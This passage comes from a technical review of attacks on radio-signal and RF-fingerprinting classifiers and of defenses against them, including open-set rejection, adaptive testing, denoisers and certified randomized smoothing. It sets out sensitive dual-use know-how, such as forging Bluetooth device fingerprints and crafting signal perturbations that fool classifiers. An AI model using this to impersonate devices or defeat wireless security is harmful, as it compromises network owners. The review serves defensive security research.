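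A concentrated error is more useful to an intruder that knows which label the CNN favors. If the system checks a claimed identity against the CNN's answer, an intruder that sends the familiar frame and claims to be device 4 would pass 98.06% of the time, while one that claims to be device 2 would never pass. An intruder that picks one of the four identities at random would pass 25% of the time, however the labels are spread, because the four percentages add up to 100%. The intruder in this study had no access to the CNN's answers, and the study does not test how it might find the right identity to claim.

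### Refusing signals below a confidence threshold

The simplest way to let a classifier refuse a signal is to set a minimum confidence. Most classifiers compute their confidence with the softmax function, which turns the scores *z* of the categories into percentages:

confidence in category *c* = exp(*z*ᶜ) / sum of exp(*z*) over all categories

The confidence depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 10, 5, 5 and 5 give the first device a confidence of 98%, and so do scores of 1, −4, −4 and −4. A signal that matches every device poorly can therefore exceed a high confidence threshold if it matches device 4 slightly better than the others.

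With the threshold set at 0.95, the CNN refused 21.19% of the familiar frames and 5.13% of the random ones, according to the paper's table. The paper's text swaps the two figures. Either way, the intruder got through in at least 78% of its attempts.

The arithmetic supports the order given in the text. The table's four device columns add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the accepted frames. The CNN assigned 52.4% of the accepted random frames to device 3. With a refusal rate of 5.13%, that would be 49.7% of all random frames, more than the 48.03% it assigned to device 3 without a threshold. A threshold can only remove frames, so the CNN must have refused at least 8.3% of the random ones, unless the two tables cover different transmissions. If the CNN was more confident about the familiar frame, as the text implies, that supports the researchers' explanation that it had learned the frame's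 pattern, whereas the table's order would count against it.

The study also reports that the threshold rarely turned away legitimate devices but gives no rate. Without one, readers cannot judge whether a stricter threshold would have been practical.

### Recognising unknown devices

Open-set recognition means identifying the known devices while rejecting all others. The usual measure of rejection is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown signal gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold, such as 0.95, because it covers all of them.

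No group appears to have repeated the six-radio experiment directly, but several studies from 2026 tested how well a system can reject unknown devices, with results that depend heavily on conditions. In *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a system on ten LoRa devices and tested it with five rogue ones. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, learned to rebuild the features of legitimate signals, and a large rebuilding error marked a signal as suspect. With simulated noise at an SNR of 40 dB, the AUROC was about 0.99 for every rogue device, but at 10 dB it ranged from 0.516 to 0.774. In real transmissions at 20 to 30 dB, it stayed above 0.72, while the system identified 91.1% of legitimate packets correctly. The established methods they used for comparison sometimes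 did worse than guessing. One scored 0.249 against one rogue device at 30 dB, which means it usually rated that device as more legitimate than the real ones.

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, trained a network on three cellular base stations and treated a fourth as unknown. Detectors tuned without any signals from the fourth station scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on one day's recordings but between 0.50 and 0.76 on the other's. An autoencoder scored 0.467. This need not contradict Ma and colleagues, because their autoencoder worked on features that another network had already extracted, while Mondal and Sundaramoorthi's had to reconstruct raw I/Q samples, in which the fingerprint is a tiny part of the signal. The study had only one unknown transmitter, so it is unclear which day's results are typical.

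The strongest contrary result comes from *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, which enrolled 35 vessels in the Istanbul Strait in September 2026 and, at least ten days later, tested whether a detector could reject 31 others. On single transmissions, softmax confidence gave an AUROC of 0.843, and the distance, inside the network, between a transmission and the most similar enrolled ones gave 0.899. Adding up the distance evidence over 50 transmissions, which takes two to eight minutes, raised the AUROC to 0.956. With the same networks, a ten-day delay lowered the AUROC by only about 0.011.

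The ship study also tested whether the network relied on the message instead of the hardware. A vessel's message includes its position and course, and a classifier given only the decoded message bits scored 0.749. Networks trained on a short stretch of signal without identity, position or movement data scored 0.873, and networks trained on an equally short stretch that contained position and course scored 0.891, so message content explains little of the result. Performance varied across vessels. The four hardest to reject, whose radios resemble those of enrolled ships, had individual scores of 0.58, 0.64, 0.82 and 0.89, and two of them had also been the worst in recordings made a day or so earlier.

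Even with a good AUROC, the operator must choose a threshold, and the right threshold changes over time. When the researchers set a threshold for 5% false alarms on the enrolment recordings and kept it for ten days, the detector raised false alarms on 20.9% of genuine trials. After they reset the threshold using about five hours of new traffic from enrolled ships, the false alarm rate was 5.3% and the detector caught 88.8% of unknown vessels. The reset assumes that no impostor was transmitting during those hours.

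All the ship recordings came from one receiver. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) warns that a new receiver distorts both the boundaries between known devices and the confidence values used for rejection, and notes that most open-set methods have been tested only with the same receiver or a mild change. In *IriSig-Spoof*, the satellite benchmark, a network rejected unknown signals with an AUROC of 0.9715, though a system that rejects them well can still confuse known satellites with one another. In the same benchmark, a detector of fake satellite signals that was nearly perfect in a familiar environment could score fake signals as more genuine than real ones in a new environment.

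### Claiming a particular identity

A test for unknown hardware does not help when one enrolled device poses as another, because the impostor's hardware is known. In the ship study, such a test scored 0.500 against these insiders, while a test that compared each transmission with the vessel it claimed to be scored 0.991. But when an unknown ship claimed to be the enrolled vessel it most resembled, the claimed-identity test caught only 58% of attempts, compared with 88.8% for the unknown-hardware test, so an operator would need both.

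Yang and colleagues had obtained a similar result in 2024, in the LoRa study that compared two transmissions at different power levels. Five rogue devices with the same circuit design as the 20 legitimate ones each claimed a legitimate identity. The score for telling them apart was 0.992 indoors and 0.993 outdoors. But detection became unreliable when a rogue device had supplied the recordings during enrolment, because the system then learned the impostor's fingerprint under the victim's name. To detect such enrolments, the team compared a network previously trained on trustworthy recordings with one trained from scratch. The rogue recordings made the first network less confident than the second. With 200 recordings per device, this difference revealed more than 90% of contaminated enrolments.

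### Forging the distortions themselves

In these detection tests the impostors used their own hardware and did not imitate another device's distortions. Other experiments test the claim that forgery is hard. In an early one, *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (2020), a software-defined radio passed for another Wi-Fi device in an office building, even from behind a 30-centimetre reinforced concrete wall. The attacker needed to receive only one packet from the victim. Newer work has extended the result to neural networks.

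Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested 31 Bluetooth devices of one model. They trained the victim's classifier on signals sent by cable, so it could not rely on each device's surroundings. The attacker had its own receiver and recordings of the target, but no access to the victim's receiver or classifier. When they fed the forged signals directly into a classifier for 12 devices, it assigned more than 97% of them to the device the attacker had chosen in advance. The classifier had no "unknown" option, so guessing would succeed 8.3% of the time. With all 31 devices, the two versions of the attack succeeded 39.6% and 50.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for guessing.

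The attack succeeded less often as the SNR fell from about 38 dB over a cable to 9 to 13 dB at a distance of seven metres. The attacker's radio distorted the signal, as expected from the standard argument, but an attacker who knew the distortions could compensate for them. This improved the success rate by up to 20% and brought it close to the rate for direct input. A classifier that received changes in the signal's phase instead of raw I/Q samples was the hardest to fool and kept its accuracy best across locations and frequencies.

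Some forgeries fail outside the conditions in which their designers tested them. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* reported that its attack succeeded in simulation. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui rebuilt the attack for their Bluetooth devices, it did very well with full access to the victim's classifier and receiver, but failed without access to the classifier.

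Albousayri and Hamdaoui's attack has not yet been tested against a system that can reject unknown devices. The ship study did not test replayed or forged fingerprints, so its result of 0.956 applies only to impostors who do not try to disguise their hardware.

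## Threat models and the testing of defenses against adaptive attackers

The lack of a test with forged fingerprints is typical of the radio literature. Researchers who study attacks usually aim them at undefended classifiers, while researchers who propose defenses choose the attackers they test against. A defense's reported accuracy means little unless the reader knows what the attacker knew about the classifier, the radio environment and the defense.

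### What each attacker had

An attack's success depends on how much the attacker knows about the network. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) measured this in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, using a recurrent network that distinguished Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals with about 91% accuracy. They computed perturbations with about 6% of the signal's power on a substitute network, which they made progressively less like the network under attack. The networks they used are now dated.

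| Network the attacker used | Victim's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| the victim itself | 12.8% |
| same design, different random starting point in training | 19.7% |
| same kinds of layers, different sizes | 34.8% |
| one layer fewer | 35.6% |
| a different type of network | 48.4% |

Guessing would give 33%. The attacker with the least suitable substitute still cost the classifier more than 40 percentage points.

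The labels "white-box" and "black-box" describe only what the attacker knows about the classifier. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes cite a 2025 taxonomy by NIST, the US standards institute, for this division, and they sort black-box attackers by whether they see the classifier's scores, only its answers, or neither. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who copy a model by querying it. Adesina and colleagues consider this out of reach for most radio attackers. A radio attacker also has to find out the legitimate signal, the channel *H*ₐ and the right moment to transmit.

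| Study | Network | Legitimate signal | *H*ₐ | Timing | Power | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson | known, or a substitute | known, or one perturbation for all | left out | aligned, or shifted at random | PSR −10 dB for the universal perturbation | digital |
| Kim and colleagues | known, or a substitute | known, or 40 earlier signals | known, or only its statistics | synchronized | limit at the transmitter | simulated channel |
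| Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler | known, or one of several substitutes | overheard | noise only | aligned, or shifted | PSR about −24 to −10 dB | digital, with added noise |
| Ma and colleagues | known to almost unknown | known, or one perturbation for all | left out | aligned, late or continuous | PSR mostly −30 to −5 dB | digital |
| Gopalakrishnan and Hailes | known, or a substitute | known, or one perturbation for all | replaced by limits on shape | aligned | PSR −40 to −5 dB | digital |
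| Liu, Xu and colleagues (FIRE) | design known, sometimes the network itself | unknown | estimated shortly before | unsynchronized | PSR about −13 dB | over the air |
| Chang and colleagues | general type known | unknown | statistics known | no shared clock | PSR −20 to −10 dB | over the air |
| Six-radio fingerprinting study (2025) | unknown | none; the intruder sends everything | unknown | free | no limit | over the air |

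The values in the power column are measured at different points. Kim and colleagues limit the power leaving the attacker's antenna; Liu, Xu and colleagues measure the power reaching the base station; and Ma and colleagues measure the change to a processed spectrogram. Two studies can therefore report the same PSR for attackers who need very different transmitters.

Entries in the timing column depend on the kind of perturbation. When Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler fitted a perturbation to one stretch of signal, a delay of one sample weakened it. On the 2016 modulation dataset, a weak perturbation did no better than noise once it was more than about ten samples late. Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation had tolerated random shifts, so timing probably matters most to an attacker who responds to each signal and will therefore always be late.

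No study in the table transmitted a perturbation on top of another device's signal to fool a modulation classifier or a fingerprinting system. None tested an attacker who learned only from a receiver's reactions, as Adesina and colleagues expect radio attackers to do. Among the over-the-air studies, only the one by Chang and colleagues included an attacker who prepared for a defense.

### Rules for testing a defense

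An adaptive attack takes the defense into account. Without one, a test can show only that a defense stops attackers who are unaware of it. Even attempts at adaptive testing often fall short. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry broke thirteen published defenses, mostly for images, whose designers had tried to test them adaptively. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 checklist by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, contains many of the usual rules for testing defenses. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) summarise current good practice as using strong adaptive attacks and describing their settings, reporting accuracy with and without an attack at equal budgets, and stating how many queries and how much computing a black-box attacker may use.

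Tests of defenses should guard against gradient masking. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the classifier's error fastest. A defense can make the gradient flat or erratic without removing the inputs that cause errors. The attack then fails to find those inputs, and the classifier looks robust. Wang, Sun and colleagues list gradient masking among the open problems for defenses in communications.

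Simple logic catches many such failures. Let *A*(*P*) be the lowest accuracy that any perturbation with power up to *P* can cause. Every perturbation allowed at *P* is also allowed at 2*P*, so

*A*(2*P*) ≤ *A*(*P*) ≤ accuracy without an attack

The second inequality holds because an attacker can always send nothing. Similarly, an attacker who knows the network can do at least as much damage as one who works from a substitute, since the first could use the substitute too. With enough power, accuracy must fall to zero, because the perturbation can turn the signal into a genuine signal of another class. When measured results break one of these rules by more than chance would explain, either the search for attacks has missed perturbations that work, or the figures being compared measure different things.

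Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that the simplest of their five networks, a multilayer perceptron, was the most robust. On one activity dataset, white-box attacks against it succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points across power levels and set-ups. Perturbations computed on other networks succeeded 7.5% of the time, and universal perturbations at a PSR of −10 dB succeeded 34.3% of the time. Because the standard deviation is so small, the white-box attack cannot have come near 34% at that power, although its attacker could have used the universal perturbation. The white-box search evidently worked badly on this network, so at least part of the network's apparent robustness comes from a weak attack.

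The other standard check is to compare the attack with random noise of equal power. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler plotted such noise beside each imperfect version of their attack and showed that a perturbation missing 300 of its 512 samples still did more damage than noise. They could not have shown this from the accuracy under attack alone.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network, so an attacker with access to the retrained network also has access to the defense. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes appear to have given their attacker this access. They retrained their five networks on perturbations at a PSR of −20 dB, then attacked them at −10 dB, which is ten times the power. On CSI-Bench, a dataset from 26 real environments, the retrained networks averaged 98.5% accuracy on person identification but only 9.0% on activity recognition, where guessing among the five activities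 would give 20%.

The attackers in the two tasks had different aims, so these results don't show that the defense works only for identifying people. An attack on activity recognition succeeded if it caused any wrong answer, while an attack on identification had to make the network name a chosen wrong person. The identification networks also hardly needed defending. Before any retraining, attacks at that power succeeded against them only 1.4% of the time, averaged over attacks with and without physical limits, so the 98.5% is about what the networks achieved undefended.

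This robust accuracy is also higher than the 97.6% that the same networks scored with no attack. Robust accuracy exceeded clean accuracy in all four of the study's identification results, for both defenses it tested. The most likely explanation is that the figure counts a recording as a success whenever the attacker missed the target, even if the network misidentified it. It would then measure resistance to impersonation rather than correct identification.

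The activity result is stronger evidence of weakness, but it is also incomplete. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes do not report the undefended networks' accuracy under the same attack, which was longer than their earlier ones, or the retrained networks' accuracy at the power used in training, so readers cannot tell how many points retraining gained. On the other activity dataset, average accuracy was 36.3% with a standard deviation of 41.0 points, so the benefit must have depended heavily on the network.

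Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler proposed a defense for attacks of unknown strength. One network estimates how strong the perturbation is, then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that strength. The estimator identified the correct strength, out of four levels, 72% of the time. Under the strongest perturbations, the original modulation classifier was about 10% accurate, close to guessing, and the defended system was about 60% accurate.

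The paper describes the attacker as having perfect knowledge of the defender, but the attacker steals the original network before the defender retrains. As described, the attacker computes perturbations on this old network, which the defender also used to generate the training examples. The new classifiers were therefore tested on almost the same perturbations they had been trained on. When the attacker switched to another standard method, DeepFool, the defense gained only about 8 points over the original classifier. The paper did not test an attacker who had the retrained classifiers, or an attack on the estimator.

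### Distillation

Adversarial training works less well on small networks, which is a problem for cheap sensors. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, trained a small modulation classifier to imitate a larger, adversarially trained one. Both are transformers, networks that compute a set of weights, called an attention map, for how much each part of a signal should influence the others. They trained the small network both to identify the modulation of perturbed signals and to produce attention maps like those of the large network.

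Under an iterative white-box attack at a PNR of −10 dB, the large network was 63.1% accurate and a small network with ordinary adversarial training was 50.8% accurate. The distilled network reached about 63% with less than a third of the large network's parameters. A network trained without any defense scored roughly 26 points lower.

The attack needed no changes to be adaptive, because distillation produces an ordinary network and the attacker had full access to it. The iterative attack did more damage than the one-step attack, and the distilled network was 80% accurate against perturbations computed on a substitute but 63% accurate when attacked directly. Both results are expected without gradient masking, which is some reassurance. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues attribute the robustness to smoothness, and measured an average gradient less than a quarter as large as that of the undefended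 network. A small gradient may reflect real stability or merely make the attacker's search harder.

Their tests mainly left out stronger perturbations. The main tests used signals labelled 10 dB and stopped at a PNR of −10 dB, where the perturbation has about 1% of the signal's power. Flowers and colleagues needed a tenth of the signal's power to reduce an older classifier to guessing. Accuracy was 63% at the strongest setting, and the tests don't show how it would change at higher power. All the attacks used gradients and added the perturbation to the classifier's input. A second dataset included fading on the legitimate signal, but not on the attacker's.

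### Cleaning the signal first

Other defenses leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the perturbation before classification. Some use a filter, which *Filtered Randomized Smoothing (2024)* combines with a certified defense. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler tested an autoencoder trained to reconstruct clean signals. With the autoencoder, accuracy on high-SNR signals fell from about 50% under the weakest perturbation to nearly 10% as the perturbation grew. They also averaged the outputs of six networks, three working on I/Q samples and three on frequencies. This ensemble reached nearly 50% against the weakest perturbation, compared with over 60% for their own defense. They showed no ensemble results for stronger perturbations.

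The perturbations for the autoencoder test appear to have been computed on the classifier alone. This makes the negative result more convincing, because the autoencoder failed even against an attacker who ignored it. Success against such an attacker would have been much weaker evidence that the autoencoder is a robust defense.

The defense in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) succeeded in the most detailed recent test of this kind. It borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. Its network learns to predict clean radio signals from versions mixed with random noise. At run time, the network receives the possibly perturbed signal and a number between 0 and 1 for how clean the signal is assumed to be. A lower number makes the network remove more noise. The classifier then labels the result.

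One study compared a denoiser with adversarial training against seven kinds of attack, using signals with 24 modulations at an SNR of 10 dB. With the cleanness setting at 0.850, the denoiser was more accurate against every attack, with gains ranging from slight to about double the accuracy. Against the strongest DeepFool setting, it was 60.1% accurate and adversarial training was 30.2% accurate. The denoiser took 1.21 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training.

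The study does not indicate that any attack took the denoiser into account, and the results suggest that none did. At a setting of 0.700, accuracy was 37.7% without an attack and between 39.0% and 40.0% under the weakest versions of three gradient attacks. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, but an attack on the whole system should lower accuracy. AutoAttack should also be at least as effective as PGD, the standard iterative attack, because it combines four methods, one of them an improved form of PGD. Yet at a setting of 0.850 and the lowest attack strength, accuracy was 46.7% under AutoAttack and 42.3% under PGD. It was lowest, at 34.6%, under MIM, a method designed to produce perturbations that transfer to other networks.

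The denoiser's better result than adversarial training, 60.1% against 30.2%, makes sense if the attacker fooled the bare classifier without accounting for the denoiser. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools its target, so it leaves the signal just across the boundary between two categories, where almost any processing can push it back. If Liu, Wang and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network directly, as is usual, the attacker had information about that defense but not about the denoiser. Adversarial training may still be the weaker defense, but this test cannot establish that.

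They chose the setting of 0.850 by weighing clean accuracy against accuracy under attack, and their table lists both for nine settings, although they also say that they used no information about the attacks. A fair test would have chosen the setting using some attacks and tested it on others.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Wireless Receivers Against Over-The-Air Attacks via Diffusion-driven Adaptation*, use a diffusion model to protect a neural receiver, which decodes data rather than classifying signals. The system adjusts each incoming signal until the diffusion model finds it plausible, then combines several predictions. They report about a tenth as many bit errors as other methods across a range of attacks, and call the defense attack-agnostic, meaning that it needs no knowledge of the attack. A low error rate against many standard attacks does not show that the defense would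 hold against one designed with knowledge of the diffusion model. Defenses for language models have the same gap. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), none of the few diffusion-based defenses for text and multimodal models has been tested against an attacker who works through the purifying step, although researchers have tested image defenses this way.

Testing a defense against more types of attack does not replace testing it against an attacker who knows how the defense works. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) evaluates its method on four standard attacks and presents the result as evidence of versatility. Liu, Wang and colleagues used seven attacks, but possibly none of them accounted for the defense.

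### Refusing suspicious signals

A system can also decline to classify a signal that looks tampered with. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024) combines adversarial training with such a rejection step. For Wi-Fi sensing, Shahriar and colleagues use the fact that a perturbation works only if its parts keep their arrangement. Their detector extracts the noise from a recording with a denoising autoencoder, shuffles it, and compares the classifier's responses to the original and shuffled noise. The response changes little for natural noise, which is still natural noise after shuffling, but changes a lot for an adversarial perturbation, which loses its effect.

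Shahriar and colleagues report AUROC values between 0.93 and 1.00 across white-box, black-box and adaptive attacks, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. In their threat model, however, "white-box" refers to the sensing classifier, and the attacker has no access to the autoencoder or to the clean recordings used to train it. That may be reasonable for a particular installation, but a manufacturer that ships the same detector in every router could not count on keeping such a central part of the defense secret for long. Chang and colleagues' detector became almost useless once the attacker had prepared for it.

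### Worst cases and attacks that someone could carry out

Security researchers distinguish feature-space attacks, which change the numbers the classifier receives, from problem-space attacks, which change those numbers by changing the real object, here a transmitted radio wave. Problem-space attacks are harder because some changes to the numbers correspond to no possible wave, as may be true of some changes to Ma and colleagues' overlapping spectrogram segments. The altered object also has to keep working, so a perturbed signal may still have to carry a readable message. Nearly all the defenses above were tested against feature-space attacks, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe even their physically constrained attacks as a stand-in for problem-space ones.

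The case for testing in feature space anyway is that it errs on the side of caution. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues chose white-box attacks because they allow a worst-case evaluation, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call their digital set-up a strict upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. They also point out that a receiver's gain control and synchronization lack usable gradients, so the standard methods cannot compute a worst-case transmission. And some attackers would act digitally, through malware on the device that runs the classifier.

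The bound is looser than they suggest. It covers only changes that stay within the chosen budget at the classifier's input, and receiver processing may shrink or enlarge a transmitted signal before it reaches the classifier. It also assumes that the search finds the best perturbation, but the search evidently did not do so for the multilayer perceptron.

Critics of worst-case testing can point to its costs. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes themselves argue that attacks without physical limits overstate the danger, and a defense built for an exaggerated danger can do harm by lowering accuracy on ordinary signals. Liu, Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. Moving the denoiser's setting from 0.900 to 0.850 lowered clean accuracy from 80.4% to 70.0%, a loss of 10.4 points. Under the weakest PGD attack it raised accuracy from 37.9% to 42.3%, a gain of 4.4 points. If a fraction *p* of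 signals is under attack, the change pays off only when

4.4*p* > 10.4(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 70%. Even for the attack and strength where the stronger cleaning helped most, roughly half of all signals would have to be under attack. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, and a security system may well prefer ten false alarms to one intruder. A spectrum regulator who wants to know what is on the air would probably not.

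Worst-case tests can also draw attention away from simpler problems that robustness to tiny digital perturbations would not have fixed, such as the uninformed intruder in the six-radio experiment or the drifting cheap receiver in Shen and colleagues' home test.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also count the attacker's extra computation as a benefit of physical limits, but this argument is weak. For one network, the limits raised the time per recording from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds, which would hardly deter anyone. The important result is that the attack's success rate fell from 98.4% to 30.3%, though its significance depends on whether the limits describe real transmissions.

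The digital worst case is still the better starting point for judging a defense. Digital tests are easy to run and repeat, and a defense that withstands an informed digital attacker will probably withstand a similar attacker who must transmit over the air. But good digital results alone are a poor reason to deploy a defense that lowers everyday accuracy by ten points. That decision also requires estimates of how often attacks happen and how much of their effect survives transmission, and the estimate of surviving effect is missing for radio-signal classifiers.

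An attacker transmitting over a real channel faces fading, delay and an unknown signal. These limits give no reason to assume that the attacker is ignorant of the defense, which may be described in a published paper. Radio researchers have often made the opposite assumptions. They gave attackers exact knowledge of the signal and perfect timing against undefended networks, then tested defenses against attackers who did not know the defense was there.

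## Certified defenses and what their guarantees cover

The defenses described so far have only been shown to withstand particular attacks, and a better attack might succeed. A certified defense calculates a certified radius for each input, with a proof that no perturbation smaller than that radius can change the classifier's answer, however much the attacker knows. Radio researchers have borrowed one such method, randomized smoothing, from image classification. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard formula for its radius. The image classifiers in that paper are dated, but researchers still use the formula, for example in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026).

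### A majority vote over noisy copies

To classify a signal, the defender makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every number in each copy, and runs the copies through an ordinary classifier. The answer is the category the classifier outputs most often. The defender chooses the standard deviation of the noise, σ.

Suppose the winning category gets a share *p*₁ of the votes and the runner-up gets *p*₂. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote has the same winner after any perturbation whose length is less than

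*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. A perturbation that changes only one sample, its I by 3 and its Q by 4, has length 5. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a share into a number of standard deviations. 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 97.7% gives about 2. Shares below 50% give negative numbers. If the winner gets 80% of the votes and the runner-up 15%, the radius is (σ/2) × (0.84 − (−1.04)), or 0.94σ.

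The proof is easiest to follow with two categories. The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the signal, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. If it moves the cloud by much less than σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that few votes can change. Cohen and colleagues showed that the classifier that would lose the most votes has a flat boundary between the categories, perpendicular to the perturbation. If the winning category has a vote share of *p*₁, that boundary is σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁) away from the signal. A shorter perturbation leaves the centre of the cloud on the winning category's side, so that category keeps more than half the votes. With any other classifier that has the same vote shares, the winning category keeps at least as many votes.

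The proof holds for any classifier, including networks too large to analyse. Most other certified defenses trace the possible effects of a perturbation through the network layer by layer, which restricts the network's design and takes a lot of computation for large networks. The formula also gives the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone.

### From 10,000 votes to a radius

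Finding the true vote shares would take infinitely many copies, so Cohen and colleagues use a small batch of copies to guess the winner and a larger batch to calculate a lower limit for its share, usually with 99.9% confidence. They then assume that the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, which simplifies the formula to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁).

Suppose that 10,000 copies all get the same label. The true share *p* could still be slightly below 100%. The chance of 10,000 matching votes is *p*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 0.1% when *p* is about 0.9993, so the defender can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 0.9993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9993) is about 3.2, the radius is 3.2σ, or 0.0032 when σ = 0.001.

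Even when the vote is unanimous, extra copies increase the radius only slowly.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit for the share | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

A defender who wants a much larger certified radius has to add stronger noise, and the classifier still has to label nearly every noisy copy correctly.

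### What a radius of 0.0032 means in decibels

The PSR that corresponds to a radius depends on the length of the signal:

PSR [dB] = 20 × log₁₀(*R* / length of the signal)

The length depends on how the experimenter scaled the signals, which varies between papers on modulation classification. According to *SigNet* (2020), the windows in the 2016 benchmark dataset have unit energy, and so a length of 1. *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (2020) rescales each signal to an average power of 1, which gives a 128-sample window a length of about 11.

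The numbers in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, which uses the 2016 dataset, suggest signals with a much smaller L2 norm. Its examples limit the perturbation's norm to 0.015 or 0.03, and its signals are about 15 dB stronger than the perturbations, so the signals' norm would be between 0.08 and 0.17. If the dataset's code had divided each window by the sum of its sample amplitudes instead of by its norm, the windows would have a norm of about 0.09, which is within that range.

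| Scaling of a 128-sample window | Signal length | PSR at a radius of 0.0032 |
|---|---|---|
| average power of 1 | about 11 | −71 dB |
| unit energy | 1 | −50 dB |
| implied by the attack figures | 0.08 to 0.17 | −35 to −28 dB |

The attack figures don't determine how the signals were scaled. The usual version of one of the attacks limits each number in the perturbation separately, and if the paper does the same, unit energy fits about as well. The PSR for this dataset could therefore be anywhere from −50 to −28 dB, which spans a factor of more than 100 in power.

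The size of a perturbation relative to the added noise does not depend on the scaling. A window of 128 I/Q samples contains 256 numbers, so the noise has a total energy of about 256σ². A perturbation of length 3.2σ has an energy of about 10σ², which is 14 dB less. To certify a window against a perturbation at a PSR of −20 dB, the defender would therefore have to add noise with a quarter of the signal's power. At −10 dB, the noise would need two and a half times the signal's power. In both cases, practically all 10,000 copies would still have to get the same label. Chang and colleagues transmitted their attacks at PSRs from −20 to −10 dB, although their target was a different kind of system.

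### Why smoothing suits radio

The length of a perturbation is a more natural measure in radio than in image classification, where it is only a rough guide to what a viewer would notice. In radio, the squared length is energy, which engineers already measure and limit. A certified radius therefore sets how much energy can arrive from the attacker before the guarantee stops applying.

Modulation classifiers also benefit from short inputs. The same calculation puts the largest certifiable perturbation 14 dB below the noise for a modulation window and 42 dB below it for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains about 150,000 numbers. This comparison exaggerates the advantage because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise. Wi-Fi sensing does not share the advantage, since its inputs can be long. Each recording in the first activity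 dataset that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used contains 85,500 numbers.

Radio classifiers already have to cope with noise, so adding a little more may reduce their accuracy less than it would an image classifier's. The receiver's own noise can't replace the added noise, however, because the vote requires thousands of copies with independent noise and the receiver records the signal only once.

### Twenty votes on a modulation

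Kim and colleagues applied smoothing to VT-CNN2 in 2020, first by adding noisy copies of the signals to the training data. With noise of σ = 0.001 or 0.005, the retrained classifier was more accurate than the original at every perturbation strength they tried. With larger values such as 0.01, it did better against strong perturbations but worse against weak ones. By their explanation, low noise did not reduce accuracy because the training set has fewer examples than the network has parameters, so additional examples help. These gains were measured against particular attacks and carry no guarantee.

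Kim and colleagues then used voting at test time, with 20 noisy copies of each signal and σ = 0.001. In one example, an attacker had perturbed a QAM64 signal to look like QAM16. Fourteen copies were labeled QAM64 and six were labeled QAM16. If the two labels were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 11.5% of the time (*p* = 0.115). The classifier abstained because they required less than 5%, which a vote of 15 to 5 would have met. In another example, the attacker had perturbed a QAM64 signal to look like 8PSK, and all 20 copies were labeled correctly. Kim and colleagues describe this defense as certified with 95% confidence.

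Kim and colleagues do not report a radius. They use Cohen and colleagues' prediction test, which checks only whether the winner of a small vote would also win a vote with unlimited copies. It does not measure how far an attacker could push the signal before the winner changed. By the formula, 20 matching votes at 95% confidence give a share of at least 0.86 and a radius of about 1.1σ, or 0.0011. Kim and colleagues do not give the length of the perturbation in the 8PSK example, so it is unclear whether this radius would have covered it. The example shows that the defense worked on one signal, but it is not a certificate without a radius.

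### Adding a filter

*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also defends VT-CNN2. It relies on clean signals in the 2016 dataset having most of their energy at low frequencies, while the energy of common perturbations is spread out. A low-pass filter, which weakens high frequencies, should therefore remove more of the perturbation than of the signal.

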